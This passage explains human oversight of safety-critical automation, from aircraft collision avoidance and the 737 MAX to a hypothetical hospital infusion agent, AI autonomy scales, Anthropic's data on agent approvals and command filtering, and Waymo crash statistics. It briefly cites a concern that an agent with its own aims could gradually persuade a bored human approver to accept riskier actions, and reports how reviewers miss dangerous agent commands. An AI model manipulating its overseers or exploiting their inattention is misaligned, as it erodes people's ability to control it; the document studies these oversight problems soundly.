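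*Emergency autoland* is meant to land an aircraft when the pilot cannot respond. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. Garmin's version is installed on more than 2,000 aeroplanes, according to AIN's *Content Archive* (2026). It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a small aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they let it land the aircraft.

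The case for obeying the collision-avoidance system became much stronger after a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same height. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate by radio, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller while the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

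The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. Under the machines' instructions, one would have climbed and the other descended. Under the controller's, the cargo jet would have stayed level while the airliner passed below. German investigators found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now instruct pilots to follow the machine even if a controller says otherwise. The machine is the better choice because its instruction is coordinated with the one given to the other aircraft, whereas the controller at Überlingen did not know what the machines had told the crews.

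### When the machine is wrong

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 20 degrees too high. The pilots used switches to bring the nose back up more than 20 times, but the software pushed it down again five seconds after each time they released the switches. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Five months later, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

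An override is useful only if people know about it and can still use it when they need it. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely after switching off the motor that the software used. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand.

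The harm from a wrong intervention also depends on which way it moves the aircraft. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft away from the ground, which is usually harmless even when it intervenes wrongly, whereas Boeing's software wrongly pushed the aircraft towards the ground. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes only once for each apparent stall, and the pilots can always counter the push by pulling back.

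### Either may stop, both must agree to go

Several of these accidents would not happen if either the human or the machine could move the system to a safe state, but both had to agree before it left that state. Factories already apply part of this rule, since anyone may press the emergency stop and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

Suppose the human and the machine each miss one danger in ten and each stop needlessly 2% of the time. If either can trigger a stop and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one danger in a hundred, but needless stops will rise to about 4%. That trade-off is worthwhile if stopping is safe and causes little disruption.

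In the Cruise crash, the rule would have kept the taxi where it first stopped until an assistant let it move, and the assistants had good reason to refuse. The rule would not have helped in Austin, because the car treated the assistant's answer as final, and a double check requires the car and the assistant to judge independently.

Half of the rule works for fighter aircraft. Either the pilot or Auto GCAS may pull up, but a pilot who needed the system's approval to fly low again could not do the job. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, observes that pilots are adamant about final authority. The Germanwings crash of March 2015 is a strong argument against giving it to them in every case. A co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing 150 people. Norris reports in *Ground Collision* that NASA thought engineers could adapt Auto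 GCAS to airliners, though it urged caution. Stopping this co-pilot would have required a version that pilots could not override, which would leave them helpless if its sensors failed, as the 737 MAX crews were.

The 737 MAX also shows that the rule works only if both parties agree on which state is safe. Each time the software pushed the nose down, the one sensor it relied on indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the rule would have permitted every push. Designers therefore have to limit the power to "make safe" to actions that do little damage if the party taking them is mistaken. That limit would rule out repeatedly pushing an airliner's nose down, but would usually allow stopping a taxi that is moving at walking pace.

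At Überlingen, there was no safe state to move to, because the safety of climbing, descending or staying level depended on what the other aircraft did. In such cases, designers need an order of precedence that everyone knows beforehand. Even such an order has gaps. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* explains that the airborne collision system gives no climb or descend commands below 1,000 feet, partly because they could be unsafe so close to landing. The airliner and army helicopter that collided near Washington in January 2025 were at about 300 feet.

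The rule also works badly where a needless stop does harm. During the San Francisco power cut, cars that waited for a human's agreement helped block the streets. A ventilator that stopped needlessly could kill the patient.

### When the nurse does not come

Suppose the infusion agent's patient has had a sedative, is in severe pain and is breathing 12 times a minute. The agent calls the nurse before raising the dose and keeps it unchanged while waiting, but nobody comes.

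In the earlier Simplex example, the pump had to stop before the rate fell below 10. If the rate can fall by 1 every five minutes, a patient at 12 could reach that limit in ten minutes. With a working monitor, the agent can hold for longer, as long as each five-minute check shows a rate of at least 11. But a normal rate can hide shallow breathing, particularly after a sedative, so the designers should also set a time limit. This is one possible sequence:

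| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No answer after 2 minutes | Holds the dose and calls a second nurse |
| No answer after 5 minutes | Calls someone outside the ward |
| No answer after 10 minutes | Lowers the dose to a level that a doctor approved in advance for this patient |
| Breathing rate below 11 at any check | Stops the pump and calls the emergency team |

The agent makes its third call to someone outside the ward because one emergency may keep both nurses at the same bed. It lowers the dose before it stops the pump because a needless stop can leave the patient in severe pain for hours. When it stops the pump, it also calls the emergency team, because only a person can give the antidote.

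The rule about safe states works fairly well here. Either the nurse or the agent may lower the dose or stop the pump, but both must agree to increase the dose or restart the pump. If a nurse orders an increase and the agent objects because of the sedative, the dose stays where it is while the nurse examines the patient. The agent should not have a permanent veto, because it may be wrong, for instance about a patient who always breathes slowly. A second clinician who has also seen the patient could overrule it.

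None of this helps if the patient stops breathing and nobody can arrive in time. The hospital has to address that risk beforehand, much as an airline plans routes that keep a twin-engine aircraft within reach of an airport. If the ward is short of staff or busy with an emergency, the agent should not raise anyone's dose until a nurse is free to respond.

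## How much autonomy should a safety-critical agent have?

The infusion agent's autonomy varies by action. It may lower a dose without permission, but it needs a nurse's approval before it raises one for a sedated patient. Engineers have rated autonomy on numbered scales since the 1970s, and regulators and companies now use these scales to decide what a machine may do without a person.

### The main scales

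In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways for a person and a computer to share control of an undersea vehicle. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history of autonomy scales back to theirs. At level 1, the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and just one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without consulting the person. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it ignores the person altogether.

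The infusion agent is at several of these levels at once:

| Action | How the agent and the nurse share it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Give the antidote | The nurse does it alone | 1 |
| Raise the dose after a sedative | The agent proposes, the nurse approves | 5 |
| Lower the dose after ten minutes without an answer | The agent goes ahead unless a nurse steps in | 6 |
| Stop the pump when breathing falls below 11 | The agent acts and calls the emergency team | 7 |
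| Hold the dose at a routine check | The agent acts, and the nurse can look it up | 8 |

The average is 5.4, which describes none of them.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a job into the four functions of sensing, analysis, decision and action, each with its own level of automation. The infusion agent does nearly all the sensing and analysis, shares the decisions with the nurse and controls the pump by itself. This division is useful for finding where human help is needed. When a sedated patient takes shallow breaths at a normal rate, the weakness is in the sensing, so the nurse has to look at the patient, because approving the decision from the same readings adds very little.

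The car industry uses SAE J3016, a standard that classifies driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 0 car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the driver must watch the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and may prompt the driver to take over. A level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, drives itself within its operating domain and can reach a safe state without a driver. A level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The infusion agent is closest to level 3, because its safe state depends on a nurse coming.

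*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off switch. The infusion agent is at about level 4 if the nurse is its user.

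"Level 3" can therefore mean a computer that offers a few options, a car that may need its driver to take over, or an agent that leads the work and asks for advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, on which it means an equal partnership between human and AI.

A single autonomy level also leaves out what the agent can do. A thermostat is near the top of most of these scales but rarely harms anyone. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that does sums without supervision has a lot of autonomy and little agency. They also point out that two levels can carry nearly the same risk. For example, an agent that can earn money on its own is hardly more dangerous than one that needs a single click of approval first. Because a "user" on their scale can be another AI, an agent at level 4 may have no human approver.

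### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy and privacy, and assessed how handing over more control affects each value. They concluded that safety, security and privacy all suffer. Steps that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm, and an agent that writes new programs can do things its guardrails don't cover. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, since agents that leave people some control can already save time and help with complicated work. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

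The main historical example is from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

The example supports human control, but the control worked because staff had independent evidence to consult. Somebody with only the faulty display could have done little. The definition of full autonomy is also a problem. The infusion agent has five commands and never writes code, so it would not count as fully autonomous even if no nurse could stop it. Mitchell and colleagues put any agent that creates and runs new code in the top class of their table of levels, even one that works in a sealed test environment. Their risk ratings are also judgements and are not based on accident rates.

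Feng and colleagues think full autonomy might be justified in a closed simulation, where the agent's mistakes cannot reach the outside world, or in work so complicated that people who intervene introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even in more ambitious projects, such as building a general AI to solve climate change or hunger. Their argument is most convincing for agents with broad access to computers. Nobody can do a complete hazard analysis for an agent that can invent new actions, so the power to stop it may be the only protection. For a narrow agent like the one on the ward, the case for human control depends much more on how good the agent and the nurse are.

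### Decisions reserved for people

Some people hold that a machine should never make certain decisions, most often the decision to kill in war, however accurate it becomes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the programmer could not foresee the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is pointless. Others object that a machine cannot grasp what it means to end a life. The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

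The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that a robot feels no fear or anger, and might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If he is right, more civilians would die if machines were kept out of the decision. Supporters of a ban can accept this and still want the ban, because their objection doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes, so testing can't settle the dispute.

The position has a practical weakness, though. A person who clicks "approve" on a list of targets has decided only in a formal sense, and the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to expect more. Anyone who wants people to decide on the use of force has to insist that they get enough time, independent evidence and real freedom to refuse. A milder version of the same question arises in hospitals, where many people would want a doctor and the family to decide when to withdraw life support, even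 if a program predicted the patient's chances better than either.

### Letting autonomy follow the evidence

Others would give an agent as much autonomy as its measured safety supports. Human review may add very little safety (Anthropic's 1,053 testers missed 86% of dangerous commands), and it can also make things worse. Suppose the infusion agent proposes 10 dangerous doses in every 100,000, and a nurse who reviews them all catches 5. If the nurse also replaces a safe dose with a dangerous one once in 10,000 reviews, that adds about 10 dangerous doses, for a total of 15. If the agent instead proposed 100 dangerous doses, the same nurse would reduce the total to 60. The hospital can avoid most of the added danger by letting the nurse block a dose increase but not order a larger dose, because the nurse's mistakes would then leave patients in pain rather than cause overdoses.

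Feng and colleagues suggest setting an agent's autonomy level by measuring how much help it needs. Testers first let it do a set of tasks alone. If it misses the target success rate, a person approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the target. A success rate doesn't measure safety, so the testers would also need a separate and much stricter target for harm. The results also depend on which cases are tested. Anthropic's command filter, for example, did far worse on some tests than on others.

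Designers can instead set the level of autonomy for each action, according to how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. The infusion agent's table does this. Anthropic aims its filter at actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's own environment. In one incident at the company, the filter flagged commands that would have killed processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

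Reversibility alone is a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent should have. A meeting reminder can't be unsent, but a wrong one does little harm. Withholding a dose is easy to reverse, yet it may leave a patient in severe pain for six hours. Feng and colleagues add that an agent may not be able to tell which actions are consequential, and that a bored approver may approve them without checking. They also worry that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade a bored approver to accept riskier actions.

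Still, this is the most useful of the four positions for a hospital, which can classify five commands in an afternoon. It works less well for an agent with a general tool such as "run a command", because a person or an automated system has to assess each command and can get it wrong.

### How much autonomy users give agents

Most of the public data on agent autonomy come from Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Half of Claude Code's stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic believes that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. Anthropic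 concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That conclusion relies partly on tests of whether a model can finish long tasks when mistakes have no consequences, which are weak evidence that it would be safe when mistakes have consequences.

Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but frequent interruptions do not prove that people are catching harmful actions. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Danger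 was not among the five most common reasons.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% as involving a person in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible. If 0.8% of the infusion agent's 288 daily decisions needed approval, the nurse would get about two requests a day. But the sample still contained about 8,000 irreversible actions, and a study of single actions cannot reveal harm that builds up over several steps. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

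By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands skip approval, and many of those rules let through almost anything. At some point, 62% had either switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Many had stopped approving each command well before Anthropic made its filter the default in August. A later Anthropic study found that people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, so they understandably tire of prompts. Anthropic argues that laws should not require approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its users' behaviour supports the argument against requiring approval of every action.

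### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a car with exactly the human death rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

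(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million figure does not depend on that distribution.

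Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths could be partly luck. Waymo does not have such a record, because this kind of count includes every death, whoever was at fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths and does not report them separately.

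The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times, and a mile driven by an old version is weaker evidence about the current one.

A hospital can use the same shortcut of 3 / r. Showing that the infusion agent causes no more than one death in 100,000 patient-nights would take 300,000 nights without a death, or more than 16 years with 50 pumps. The hospital could instead count a warning sign, such as breathing below 8 breaths a minute. Showing that this happens on no more than one night in 1,000 would take 3,000 nights without a case, or two months with the same pumps. The shorter test is useful only if agents that avoid the warning sign also avoid deaths, and they may not, because a patient taking shallow breaths at a normal rate could die without showing the sign.

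### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Car safety researchers use injuries in much the same way. These are Waymo's crash rates per million miles up to June 2026, next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

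Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The gap was largest at junctions, where it had 15 crashes with injuries against an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

These are strong results. An earlier analysis, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, so the advantage has lasted while the distance has grown nearly fortyfold. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types across all American driverless companies that file reports. It cannot measure crash rates, but its findings are consistent with these results for junctions and single-vehicle crashes.

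Several things could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Police never hear about many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the injury figures but not in the other two rows, where its advantage probably looks too small. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which could make Waymo's advantage look too large. A study with the insurer Swiss Re dealt with part of this problem by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for cars from 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

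The comparison also leaves out freeways, where California has since barred Waymo's driverless cars. A very good average on city streets did not guarantee that the cars would recognise a closed lane on Route 101. The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it omits the taxi that passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding and the cars that blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

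### Safety cases

Since no developer can drive 275 million miles before launch, the decision to launch must also depend on other evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer defines "safe enough", breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For the infusion agent, the main claim might be that it adds no more than one death per 100,000 patient-nights on one kind of ward. The smaller claims would be that the hazard analysis found the important dangers, the filter stops the pump in time, nurses catch at least half of the dangerous proposals, and the agent recognises patients outside its operating domain.

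Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release. It divides the possible hazards into groups, sets criteria for each and checks the evidence against them. The crash figures after release are a test of whether the process worked.

For the most critical systems, such as aircraft controls, engineers may have to show less than one failure in a billion uses. By the 3 / r rule, that would take three billion tests without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers make up for the tests they can't run with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, but the two consider such understanding out of reach for machine learning. A safety case for a learned agent therefore has to rely on the simpler layers around it.

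Safety cases can also fail because the people who write them already believe the system is safe. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer that wants to launch a product has a similar reason to look for evidence that it is safe. Outside reviewers help if they can see the raw results and have the power to refuse approval.

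Another problem is that the system can change after testing. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which an independent body would issue after testing that an agent operates at or below a given level of autonomy. The certificate lapses if the developer gives the agent a new tool or moves it to a new environment. They suggest that a level 3 certificate could support a safety case, because the agent will consult its user before risky actions. But consulting the user makes the agent safer only if the user notices the danger. A hospital that measured how often its nurses caught dangerous actions during a quiet month would have to measure it again when the ward was full.

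### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

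These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them this year. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers all the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring and policing. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. This would probably include the infusion agent, as part of a medical device. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use.

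Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some, including certain defensive systems that people supervise. The department can change the directive because it is the department's own policy, not an act of Congress.

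Rules for driverless cars differ by country. In the United States, the federal regulator requires companies to report crashes and can investigate them, while states decide whether the cars may use their roads, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways. A 2021 German law requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off a driverless vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

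Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 focuses more on results, calling for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than matching the average driver in Waymo's figures, and it is harder to test. Waymo has compared its cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulated conflicts, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.
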